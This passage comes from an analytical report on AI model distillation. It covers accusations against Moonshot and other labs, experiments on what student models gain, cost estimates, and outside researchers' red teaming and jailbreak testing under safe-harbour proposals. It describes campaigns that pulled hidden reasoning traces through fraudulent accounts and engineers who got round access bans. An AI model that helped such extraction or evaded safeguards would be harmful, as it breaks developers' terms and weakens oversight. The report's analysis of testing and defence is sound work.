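| Was the material public or behind an account? | Behind an account | Behind an account, later reached through personal accounts and an intermediary | Behind an account |
| Did the taker agree to terms or see a refusal? | OpenAI's terms forbid training competing models | Anthropic's terms forbid it, and Anthropic cut xAI off in January 2026 | Anthropic's terms forbid building a competing product |
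| Was expression or behaviour copied? | xAI learned from the answers, by Musk's account | xAI trained a coding model on the answers, reportedly | Anthropic alleged no copying |
| Does the result compete with its source? | Yes | Yes | Yes, though Anthropic did not say that GPT-5 learned from Claude |
| Who can enforce a refusal? | OpenAI, by ending contracts | Anthropic, but engineers reportedly got round the ban | Anthropic, by withdrawing API access |

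American developers enforce the ban against one another by ending service and making public accusations, but their appeals to the government have been about Chinese companies.

Commercial rivalry can explain why Anthropic refused OpenAI and Windsurf, and Kaplan said as much, but national security cannot. Rivalry also helps to explain the Cursor case, where Anthropic had a supplier to keep happy. The safeguards argument should apply to xAI as well. One real difference Anthropic could point to is that the Chinese companies usually release open-weight models, so nobody can monitor how people use them. But an American company that did the same would deserve the same treatment.

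The fears about China may still be sincere. A company can want to protect both its market and its country, and it may have good reason to treat a rival government's suppliers as the greater danger. Leniency toward xAI also doesn't normally give anyone else permission to break the terms. A developer may decide not to sue because a lawsuit would cost too much or would risk a ruling that the clause is unenforceable.

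The uneven treatment matters most to newcomers. xAI lost Claude, but its owner had data centres that Anthropic wanted to rent and a coding tool that Anthropic wanted to supply. OpenAI could point out that Anthropic still depended on OpenAI's goodwill for API access. A start-up with ten employees has nothing to bargain with when a developer decides that the start-up has become a competitor.

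## Moonshot's Kimi models: how much copying outputs gains a rival

Moonshot AI, based in Beijing, makes the Kimi models, which anyone may download and run. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Kimi K3 from Anthropic's models. In September OpenAI blamed people linked to Moonshot for collecting the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. Both accusations are about what Moonshot took, but the case for banning distillation also depends on how much a company gains by doing it.

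### The accusations over Kimi

According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, the activity began in the first week of July. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that on 24 and 25 July OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted a pattern it associated with extraction. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it shut the campaign down. OpenAI also said that the operators had not broken its encryption, entered its databases or read other people's stored conversations.

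OpenAI's account of what happened is more credible because it can count the requests that reach its own servers and because outside researchers reported a similar weakness to it in August. The link to Moonshot is less well supported. OpenAI attributed only a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot and was unsure whether the rest was related. It published no evidence for the attribution and told Johnson that it was holding back details for security reasons. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many of the 15,000 users had anything to do with Moonshot.

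OpenAI also saw only the collection of outputs, not any training on them. It called the activity "consistent with adversarial distillation", which was more cautious than some of the coverage. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, wrote that OpenAI had accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation to improve its own models. If Moonshot trained on this material, most of it probably came too late for Kimi K3, which Kratsios was already discussing in July.

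Kratsios's claim concerned Claude, and the best public evidence for it is Anthropic's September report that Moonshot had saved some of Claude's answers for training. Anthropic could not see what Moonshot did with them, because Moonshot trains its models on its own computers. The three security agencies also named Kimi K3 in their September advisory.

Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but his article includes no reply. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the September advisory on 9 September, saying that the accusations had no factual or legal grounds and that distillation was a neutral, widely used technique. American developers would agree about the technique, since they distil their own models, but this does not answer the charge about fraudulent accounts.

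### What a student learns

Researchers can measure the gain from distillation directly when they control the student model, the teacher's answers and the test. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues trained open models of 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

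The students did much worse on tests with right and wrong answers. They closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT in factual knowledge, coding or general problem solving, except on tasks that closely resembled their training data. They had learned to write fluent, confident, well-organised answers that were no more accurate. Starting from a larger base model helped more than training on more of ChatGPT's answers.

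Two years later the results were different, because teacher models had begun to write out long reasoning traces. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) picked 1,000 questions, mostly in mathematics, and collected the reasoning and answers of a Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They used these to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips.

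Before training, the student solved 8 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school pupils. Afterwards it solved 15, and 17 when the researchers made it continue each time it was about to stop early. That was better than o1-preview, the first reasoning model OpenAI released. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the student improved from 49% to 60%, but o1-preview scored 73%.

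The 1,000 solutions came from a pool of 59,000. The researchers also trained a student on the whole pool, and it solved 16 AIME problems, one more than the student trained on 1,000. The most likely explanation is that Qwen already had most of the mathematical knowledge it needed and only had to learn to work through a problem at length. A thousand examples can teach that, but they can't supply much chemistry that the student hasn't already learned.

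In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek (2025) trained two copies of the same Qwen base model. It distilled R1 into one copy by training it on about 800,000 samples prepared with R1. It trained the other for more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training rewards the attempts that succeed. The distilled copy scored 72.6% on the AIME, compared with 47% for the other copy and 79.8% for R1 itself. DeepSeek concluded that distillation was economical and effective, but that going beyond the best existing models would probably take a stronger base model and more reinforcement learning.

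*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten, Keh and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1,000 experiments on what makes good training data for reasoning. The final student model, with 7 billion parameters, was trained on 1.2 million solutions and scored 53% on the 2025 AIME and 54% on GPQA Diamond. The best teacher was QwQ-32B, an open-weight Alibaba model, even though R1 did better on the same kinds of test, so a distiller does not always need the strongest model on the market.

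In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained students on GPT-5's answers and reported that a 14-billion-parameter student roughly matched GPT-5 in chatbot comparisons scored by an automatic grader. A similar test made the students of 2023 look better than they were, because it also measured which answer reads better. The result does not show that a model of that size knows or can do as much as GPT-5.

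Anthropic and OpenAI have since run experiments with their own leading models. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Opus 4.8, a student model trained on full reasoning traces solved 43 more of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems than one trained on summaries. Anthropic added in its September report that distillation can give a "significant uplift" in coding, tool use and logical reasoning from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected, but it gave no figures.

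OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, presents distillation as a safety issue. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that, in OpenAI's experiment, student models trained on exact reasoning traces did better at coding and defensive security work than those trained on summaries. The advantage remained after both groups had a short round of reinforcement learning. O'Shei doesn't give the students' scores.

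| Teacher | Student | Training data | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Open models, up to 13 billion parameters | Up to 150 million tokens | About 70% of answers rated equal or better; little gain in accuracy | Gudibande and colleagues, 2023 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 1,000 solutions | AIME from 27% to 57%, GPQA Diamond from 49% to 60% | Muennighoff and colleagues, 2025 |
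| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | About 800,000 samples | AIME 72.6% (teacher 79.8%), GPQA Diamond 62.1% (teacher 71.5%) | DeepSeek, 2025 |
| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1.2 million solutions | AIME 53%, GPQA Diamond 54% | Guha and colleagues, 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | SWE-bench Verified 80.4% with full reasoning, 71.8% with summaries | Anthropic, 2026 |
| An OpenAI model | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Exact reasoning beat summaries; no scores | OpenAI, 2026 |

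The rows use different editions of some tests, so they are not a ranking. But they suggest that style transfers most easily, and that a patient approach to mathematics or code transfers well to a student model that already has the background. Knowledge transfers less well, partly because a small model can store less of it.

Distillation can also transfer caution. Gudibande and colleagues found that student models trained on a broad mix of ChatGPT's answers wrote less toxic text, apparently because they had copied its style. This doesn't refute Anthropic's claim that safeguards are lost, but it suggests that some of the loss comes from what distillers choose to collect, and that a conscientious distiller could keep more of the safeguards.

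None of these experiments matches Moonshot's situation. The student models in the academic experiments were small, while a company training a model the size of Kimi K3 starts much closer to its teacher in ability. Anthropic and OpenAI used stronger teachers, but they published too little for others to reproduce their results and left out the students' scores before distillation.

### What the answers cost

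Anthropic counted more than 13 million exchanges in MiniMax's campaign, the largest of the three it described in February. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens of output, the total would be 26 billion tokens. Anthropic charged $25 per million output tokens for its Opus models in early 2026, so that output would have cost $650,000.

The answers may have been much longer. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that builds open models, estimated that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. That is roughly 9,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) quotes his figures in a June 2026 paper on adversarial distillation. Resellers on the Chinese grey market also charge 70% to 90% less than the official price.

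| Output per exchange | Total for 13 million exchanges | At $25 per million tokens | At grey-market prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 26 billion tokens | $650,000 | $65,000 to $195,000 |
| 10,000 tokens | 130 billion tokens | $3.25 million | $325,000 to $975,000 |
| 25,000 tokens | 325 billion tokens | $8.1 million | $0.8 million to $2.4 million |

Customers also pay for the tokens they send, at a lower rate. At $5 per million, prompts averaging 20,000 tokens would add $1.3 million. Coding prompts are often that long because the model has to read the program before changing it.

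CNAS puts the cost of a frontier training run at hundreds of millions of dollars and cites a forecast by the research group Epoch AI that it will pass $1 billion by 2027. The official prices in the table are 0.2% to 2.7% of the cost of a $300 million run.

That comparison understates the cost of distillation. The $650,000 buys only text, and the distiller still needs a capable base model and the chips to train it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a student model's gains depend on the computing power available to train it as well as on the number of outputs. The larger estimates are also not negligible for some companies. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run of its V3 model at $5.6 million, less than the highest figure in the table.

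A fairer comparison is with other ways of getting the same data. At a hypothetical $50 per solution, paying skilled people to write 13 million solutions would cost $650 million, a thousand times the lowest estimate. Few companies would order that many. A company that wanted worked solutions in bulk would more realistically generate them with its own, weaker model or with an open-weight one.

Even at 2,000 tokens an exchange, MiniMax could have collected 26 billion tokens. That is about a quarter of one per cent of the more than 10 trillion Anthropic used for Opus 5. But fine-tuning, which follows that bulk training, uses far less data. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on 6.4 billion tokens, and MiniMax could have collected about four times as much.

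### The case against alarm

Lambert argues that distillation is ordinary industry practice and that most of it is fairly harmless data processing. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, published by Lawfare and LawAI, Sokhansanj (2026) accepts that mass distillation through false accounts deserves a response. But he objects to treating distillation itself as theft and doubts that anyone knows how much it contributes to the strength of Chinese models.

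His best evidence comes from DeepSeek, which accounted for only about 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February, yet its models were among the strongest in China. If copying Claude were the main source of Chinese progress, MiniMax should have been far ahead. By Lambert's token estimates, DeepSeek's share would have been about 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning data.

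The argument is a good reason not to judge how much a company gained from Claude by its number of exchanges, but it is weaker as evidence that distillation matters little. Anthropic counted only the exchanges it detected on its own service, and DeepSeek could have distilled other companies' models. Muennighoff and colleagues also got a large improvement from 1,000 solutions, so a few well-chosen requests can help more than many routine ones. And in September, after Sokhansanj wrote, Anthropic reported 12.1 million exchanges with DeepSeek in two weeks of July.

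Sokhansanj wrote in July that the trade-secret argument would be stronger if distillers were obtaining full hidden reasoning, but that there was no evidence of this. By the end of September, both Anthropic and OpenAI had reported distillers doing so. Their reports are not proof in a lawsuit, but they describe reasoning that ordinary customers do not receive.

### The security analysts' answer

CNAS describes four uses for a stronger model's answers:

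- writing new training examples;
- supplying reasoning traces for a student to imitate;
- removing errors and duplicates from existing data;
- grading a student's attempts during reinforcement learning.

The last two include much of what Lambert considers harmless. Judging whether a student model has correctly translated an entire program into another language takes a far more capable grader than checking a sum does. A company without such a grader might not be able to train its model on these tasks at all. This reply is fair, though it applies much better to grading than to removing duplicates.

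The paper also argues that once one Chinese company has built a better model with Claude's help and released it, every other Chinese company is free to distil it. And when Claude writes the training data, it runs on American chips, so the Chinese company can save its own scarce chips for training.

CNAS concedes that nobody has measured the total effect. Researchers would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that belongs to the Chinese companies. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question. Chinese models come closer to American ones on software tests such as SWE-bench Verified than on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI, but that could be because their developers copied Claude's coding or because they concentrated on skills that customers pay for.

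CNAS therefore relies partly on the companies' behaviour, writing that if the campaigns were not worthwhile, "it would be a remarkable strategic error". But a company that pays $650,000, or even $8 million, for millions of answers needs only a modest improvement to justify the cost. The campaigns show that the companies expect some benefit, but not that they expect a large one.

The paper's other evidence is suggestive. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". Epoch AI found that distillation meaningfully improved some public models on particular tests. China's industry for buying expert-written training data is less developed than America's, so Chinese developers may depend more on answers from American models.

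Divided equally among the three companies, the tokens taken from Claude would come to 50 billion to 133 billion each, or about 8 to 21 times R1's fine-tuning data. That is roughly one order of magnitude, so CNAS overstates the gap when it writes that, even divided among the three, the tokens exceeded R1's data "by orders of magnitude". The shares were also far from equal, as DeepSeek's shows.

CNAS thinks policymakers cannot wait for complete information, because the gap could matter more once AI speeds up AI research. Sokhansanj wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to study first whether distillation improves dangerous abilities, removes safeguards or adds anything that open-weight models do not already provide. Both sides want better experiments. There is a strong case for stopping fraudulent accounts, but until those experiments are published,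 the argument for broader restrictions depends on a guess about how much distillation helps.

### Who benefits from a ban

The economic argument for the output clause is that it protects the incentive to invest. Suppose a developer spends $500 million on a new model, then earns a profit of $100 million a month until competitors catch up. If that takes ten months, the developer comes out $500 million ahead. If distillation cuts it to three, the developer loses $200 million and may not build the next model.

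The example is too pessimistic in assuming that profits stop when a competitor catches up, since customers don't all leave at once. Distilled students also tend to stay somewhat behind their teachers, as the DeepSeek experiment showed. Developers have kept spending more on each training run even though distillation has been common for years. Nobody can say how much more they would have spent without it, but there is little sign so far that copying has made frontier models unprofitable to build.

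Opponents of the ban argue that it entrenches the leading companies by closing the cheapest way for a newcomer to catch up. At $25 per million tokens, a university laboratory with $50,000 could buy 200,000 solutions of 10,000 tokens each, far more than Muennighoff and colleagues used. The same sum would not cover a thousandth of a frontier training run. According to Sokhansanj, Kratsios wrote in his April memorandum that legitimate distillation is a "vital part" of producing open models and keeping the industry competitive.

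Sokhansanj adds that developers have drawn on open-source software, published research and other people's writing. He expects AI to become more concentrated if they gain broad rights to stop others from learning from their models. Companies that crawled the web before sites began restricting access would then have an advantage in both web data and model outputs.

Newcomers can still learn from open-weight models, and *OpenThoughts* shows that a good open model can be a better teacher than a stronger model. The Allen Institute for AI used distillation in building its open model Olmo 3. The ban therefore sets a law-abiding start-up back by the difference between what it can learn from the best open model and what it could learn from the best closed one. That difference is largest for the newest abilities, such as long software tasks, which customers pay most for.

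Neither side has addressed one weakness in the ban. Several of the strongest open models used as teachers come from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other companies that American developers accuse of distilling Claude. If the accusations are right, American start-ups that obey the terms have been learning from Claude indirectly through these models. If the developers' new defences succeed, the open models may improve more slowly, and the start-ups that depend on them will fall further behind as well.

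The defences can be effective. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to obtain protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, O'Shei reports. He objects that hiding reasoning from distillers also hides it from honest customers, who pay for it and need it to notice when an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, is going wrong.

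Patents and copyright deal with a similar conflict by protecting an invention or a book for a limited time. Output clauses have no such limit, so a customer still may not train a competitor on the answers of a 2024 model, even though that model no longer gives its developer much of a lead. A clause that expired a year after a model's release would protect most of the developer's head start and let newcomers legally train on the outputs of a model only a year old.

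Comparing the OpenAI campaign with the *s1* experiment shows how differently the same ban can work.

| Question | The campaign against OpenAI | *s1* and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Was the material public or behind an account? | Behind accounts, and hidden even from paying customers | Behind an account, but Google showed the reasoning to users |
| Did the taker agree to terms or see a refusal? | OpenAI's terms forbid extracting data and training competitors | Google's terms forbid training competing models |
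| Was expression or behaviour copied? | The operators wanted the model's reasoning | The student learned to reason at length |
| Does the result compete with its source? | Yes, if the answers went into Kimi, as OpenAI suspects | Hardly: researchers gave the model away, though a company could build on it |
| Who can enforce a refusal? | OpenAI, which took about four weeks to stop the campaign | Google, but 1,000 requests look much like ordinary use |

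Both groups wanted reasoning, and the output clause treats their purpose much the same. The important differences are that Google had chosen to show its model's reasoning and that the researchers published what they had done. It is almost impossible for a developer to catch a small laboratory that hides its work, but published methods give the developer all the evidence it needs to close the laboratory's account.

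## Researchers who test models without an invitation

Researchers who publish a test of a commercial model often include evidence that they broke its developer's rules. Developers write those rules to stop criminals and people who copy models, but outside testers also send requests in bulk, try to get past safeguards and keep the answers.

### How the rules reach testers

OpenAI's consumer terms forbid people to extract ChatGPT's output with automated programs. Its API allows automated requests, but the answers may differ from those on the chat page. *Testing the Black Box* (2026), a paper on the obstacles to testing health chatbots, points out that an API test can miss the effects of account memory, cookies or safety software specific to the chat page. Someone who wants to know what a chatbot tells a worried parent about a fever may therefore have to automate a browser. OpenAI can respond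 with CAPTCHAs, limits on the number of requests, account closure or a lawsuit.

Rules against misuse also forbid people to probe a model's safeguards. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Criminals write jailbreaks, and so do researchers who attack models to find and report their flaws, which is called red teaming. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney prohibited such tests. Shayne Longpre also led the audit of websites' refusals, and his co-author Peter Henderson later studied the output clause.

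The output clause affects fewer testers, because publishing a score does not compete with a chatbot. It matters to those who train models on the answers. For example, OpenAI's exception for in-house classifiers would not cover a university that used GPT's answers to train a model for grading other models and then gave that model away.

Developers would find it hard to sue most testers. After *Van Buren*, someone who uses their own account for a forbidden purpose probably does not break the main anti-hacking law, and running a benchmark causes little loss that a developer could claim. A developer can instead close the researcher's account without going to court or proving anything, and the researcher then loses the tool for every other project that depends on it.

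### Suspensions and refusals

Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended while they were doing work in the public interest. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, had suspended the most. Longpre and colleagues withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders cannot check the reasons for the suspensions.

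In one public case, the artist Reid Southen and the writer Gary Marcus reported in January 2024 that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. He lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and the company's bans on credit cards and email addresses made it harder to open new accounts. Southen later co-wrote the safe-harbour proposal with Longpre.

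In its December 2023 terms, Midjourney warned anyone who knowingly infringed copyright and cost the company money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money". This warning may apply to a researcher who makes an infringing image to prove that Midjourney can produce one.

Suspensions are only part of the effect, because the terms also deter some researchers from starting. Longpre and colleagues drew on conversations with people who had done the work, and acknowledged that this left out anyone the terms had deterred. Some of those who went ahead chose milder attacks or shared their findings only with close contacts.

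Distillation has since given developers another reason to be suspicious of outside researchers. In February 2026 Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because distillers had most often used these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. The checks are reasonable, but they also apply to genuine academics.

Anthropic has also cut off biologists because it feared their work with Claude could help someone make a weapon. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that they had hidden their location and purpose, though Anthropic did not know what they intended. They were not testing Claude, but a tester who wants to see how it treats an ordinary stranger might hide the same things.

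The US government can also close off access. On 12 June 2026 the White House told Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by pausing the models for everyone, including security specialists, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Anthropic had asked a well-known bug hunter to assess concerns that Amazon had raised about the models' security. Administration officials then called the researcher a "radical Democrat", according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Axios said the dispute raised the broader question of whether the government was creating unwritten rules for AI security research.

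### Did the *Times* "hack" ChatGPT?

The *New York Times* supported its 2023 lawsuit with examples of ChatGPT repeating its articles almost word for word. In late February 2024 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case and accused the newspaper of having "paid someone to hack" its products. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024), OpenAI said that the tester had needed tens of thousands of attempts, exploited a bug and used deceptive prompts that broke its terms. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says New York Times Used Prompt Hacking for Articles* (2024) reported that OpenAI also called the tester a "hired gun".

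The *Times* replied two weeks later that prompting with the first few words or sentences of an article had been enough to get its text. It objected to OpenAI accusing it of wrongdoing for "detecting OpenAI's theft" of its work, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI's Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024).

Both accounts could be true, since a simple prompt may still need thousands of attempts. The number of attempts is relevant to how often ordinary readers get *Times* articles from ChatGPT, and OpenAI's later count of 24 reproductions in 20 million conversations suggests that they rarely do. But the rarity does not rule out that the model had stored the articles, because a model could hardly reproduce a long article from its opening words without having learned the text.

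"Hacking" usually means breaking into a computer, but OpenAI's complaint was about what the tester typed into its product, which is a breach of contract at most. OpenAI does not publish a list of the articles it trained on, so a newspaper that suspects copying has few ways to check other than prompting the model. A developer that could enforce a ban on such prompts could stop outsiders from collecting evidence against it. Longpre and colleagues found a similar problem in the licence for Meta's Llama 2, which ended users' access if they used the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation.

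### The proposal for two safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two promises. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would not sue anyone who tested its models in good faith. It would treat the testing as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under the DMCA and waive any of its terms that forbade the research. Under the technical safe harbour, it would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise the researcher's account, offer a transparent appeal and restore any account it had wrongly suspended.

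In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, respect users' privacy and avoid disrupting the service. They would keep the details of a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company would not be the only judge of good faith.

The researchers surveyed seven companies in early 2024, and none fully met these terms.

| Company | Protection for testers | Explained in detail how it enforced its rules | Gave some reason for blocking a request | Allowed appeals |
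|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and, from January 2024, academic research on model safety | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research, with Anthropic as sole judge of good faith | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Security and privacy research, with Meta as sole judge | No | No | No |
| Google | None | No | Yes | No |
| Cohere | Stress tests allowed if the tester reported harmful outputs | No | No | No |
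| Inflection | None | No | Yes | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |

The proposal also explains how a company could tell researchers from criminals. Researchers would register in advance, giving their name, API key, institution, topic and timetable. If the company's software flagged an account, staff would look for a matching registration and could suspend the account if there was none. Otherwise, they would check whether the requests fitted the registered plan and whether the researcher had followed the rules on disclosure. If they still had doubts, they could suspend the account and contact the institution. Alternatively, universities and non-profits could approve researchers themselves and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan had already acted as an intermediary for researchers studying Meta's social media data.

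One objection is that criminals would pretend to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answered that the protection would depend on what people did, so someone who sold a jailbreak would not qualify. That works for the legal promise, because a judge can examine the conduct afterwards, but less well for the technical one. If a company lets a stranger keep asking about pathogens while it checks their form, it may discover bad faith too late.

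The researchers conceded that wider access conflicts with companies' wish to protect sensitive data, that the meaning of good faith may have to change as new risks appear, and that they had written the proposal around US law. They also wanted more evidence on whether the benefits would outweigh the added misuse. A company's promise would not protect anyone from criminal charges, and in some countries it is a crime to generate certain images even for a test.

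Registration would also favour people with an institution behind them. Southen, working as an independent artist, might have had nobody to vouch for him.

### Why the Copyright Office refused an exemption

Researchers also sought an exemption from the DMCA's ban on bypassing access controls. The US Copyright Office reviews such exemptions every three years. Jonathan Weiss petitioned for one covering research into bias in generative AI, and security groups and academics, including Longpre, wanted it to cover other harmful outputs too. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research. Opponents included the organisations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, which feared that the exemption would apply to players with AI features.

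In October 2024, the U.S. Copyright Office refused to recommend a DMCA exemption for this research. In its *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Office accepted that the research probably did not infringe copyright, but found that the DMCA was not preventing it. Logging in with a valid password does not bypass the login, even on an account opened after a ban. A researcher who spaces out requests to stay under a rate limit is complying with it, and OpenAI's documentation explains how to do this.

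The Office thought the real obstacle was that companies control closed services and can shut researchers out. It quoted the safe-harbour proposal, which had said that legal protection does not prevent suspensions. Suzy Wilson, the Office's general counsel, said the decision did not judge the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201" (IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024)).

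Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that advises on exemptions, had made a different recommendation. In its letter to the Office, NTIA (2024) complained that companies use access controls for purposes unrelated to copyright, such as resisting research that could uncover flaws in their products.

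The refusal partly helps testers, because it suggests that using an ordinary account does not break the DMCA. But it does not bind judges, and the Office said it had little evidence on one technique, switching internet addresses. Judge Engelmayer has since allowed Reddit to pursue its DMCA claims over SearchGuard, so a tester who gets an automated browser past a CAPTCHA runs a greater risk than one who uses an API. The next review is due in 2027.

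### What companies offer now

In late January 2024, before the proposal was published, OpenAI responded to a draft by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues called this the closest to a full legal safe harbour, but thought its scope was still ambiguous.

Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic welcomes good-faith reports of vulnerabilities in its systems. Its usage policy allows users to do security research on systems they own, on other systems with the owner's authorisation, or within an authorised bug bounty (a programme that pays people who report flaws) or disclosure policy. Anthropic owns Claude's safeguards, so under that rule outsiders would need its permission or a place in one of its programmes to test them.

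HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, has published wording closer to the legal safe harbour. A company that adopts its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* exempts good-faith AI research from conflicting terms and promises not to sue over it. The promise covers only systems the company controls and research reported while its programme is active.

A developer could adopt both safe harbours without waiting for Congress. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that developers publish explicit permission to test, channels for reporting many kinds of harm, and a promise not to retaliate against researchers who find problems. Evaluators under contract can negotiate their own safe harbour, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests, but that does not protect researchers without a contract.

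### The European code

Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to more. Signing is a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies only to the most advanced models, and its drafters expected it to cover about 5 to 15 companies.

Each company that signs promises to give "an adequate number" of independent outside evaluators free access to three things:

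- the most capable version of the model on the market;
- the version with the fewest safeguards;
- the reasoning traces of both, where they exist.

Developers hide those traces from customers to prevent distillation, so the code separates testers' access from everyone else's. A company may withhold access if it can show that the model is no riskier than one already judged safe.

The company must also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators in court or by technical means such as suspension. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days (about six weeks), half the usual period in Longpre's proposal.

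Companies that sign also agree not to train on evaluators' questions, or on the model's answers to them, without permission. This gives evaluators a right much like the one developers claim through their output clauses. Evaluators have good reason to want it, because a test no longer gives a fair result once the model has trained on its questions.

The code does not go as far as Longpre and colleagues wanted. It does not specify how many evaluators are enough, and the company chooses them, although it must publish its criteria for doing so. The promise against retaliation appears to cover only those evaluators, so a researcher who opens an account and starts testing would still depend on the company's ordinary terms.

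### When a benchmark looks like distillation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare models. A careful benchmark run can have all the hallmarks of distillation that Anthropic listed in February 2026: very high volume in a few areas, highly repetitive requests and a focus on whatever is most valuable for training a model.

Consider an evaluator who wants to measure how well a model writes software, using 1,000 tasks. The model's answers vary, so the evaluator tries each task 10 times. They also test five settings, such as different amounts of reasoning, and two wordings of the instructions, in case the wording affects the score:

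$$1{,}000 \times 10 \times 5 \times 2 = 100{,}000 \text{ calls}$$

At 2,000 tokens an answer and $25 per million tokens, the run would cost $5,000. It would be as large as some of the campaigns that developers have reported as extraction.

| Reported campaign, 2026 | Volume | Compared with the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models, two days in July | 16,000 prompts | About a sixth |
| Gemini, reported in February | Over 100,000 prompts | About the same |
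| DeepSeek and Claude, reported in February | Over 150,000 exchanges | 1.5 times |
| Xiaomi and Claude, 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 exchanges | 4 times |
| Moonshot and Claude, reported in February | Over 3.4 million exchanges | 34 times |
| MiniMax and Claude, reported in February | Over 13 million exchanges | 130 times |
| Alibaba and Claude, May to July | Over 151 million exchanges | 1,510 times |

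The largest distillation campaigns use far more calls than a single benchmark run. But when a model works as an agent, one attempt at a task can take dozens of calls. At 40 calls per attempt, a run of 100,000 attempts would need 4 million calls, more than Anthropic reported for Moonshot in February.

Evaluators' use of a model can resemble distillation in more than volume. DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria, and many evaluators use the same method to score tests that have no single right answer. MiniMax switched quickly to a new Claude model, and evaluators also hurry to test new models. Anthropic also noticed accounts that shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. A professor who pays for five students' accounts from one grant could produce the same pattern.

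A developer could look for differences between evaluators and distillers. The benchmark repeats each of its 1,000 questions a hundred times, whereas a distiller usually wants many different questions. Many benchmarks are public, so the developer can recognise the tasks. An honest evaluator also doesn't need thousands of accounts under false names. But a distiller who wants to estimate a teacher model's probabilities also has to repeat prompts, and some evaluators keep their questions secret so that developers cannot train on them.

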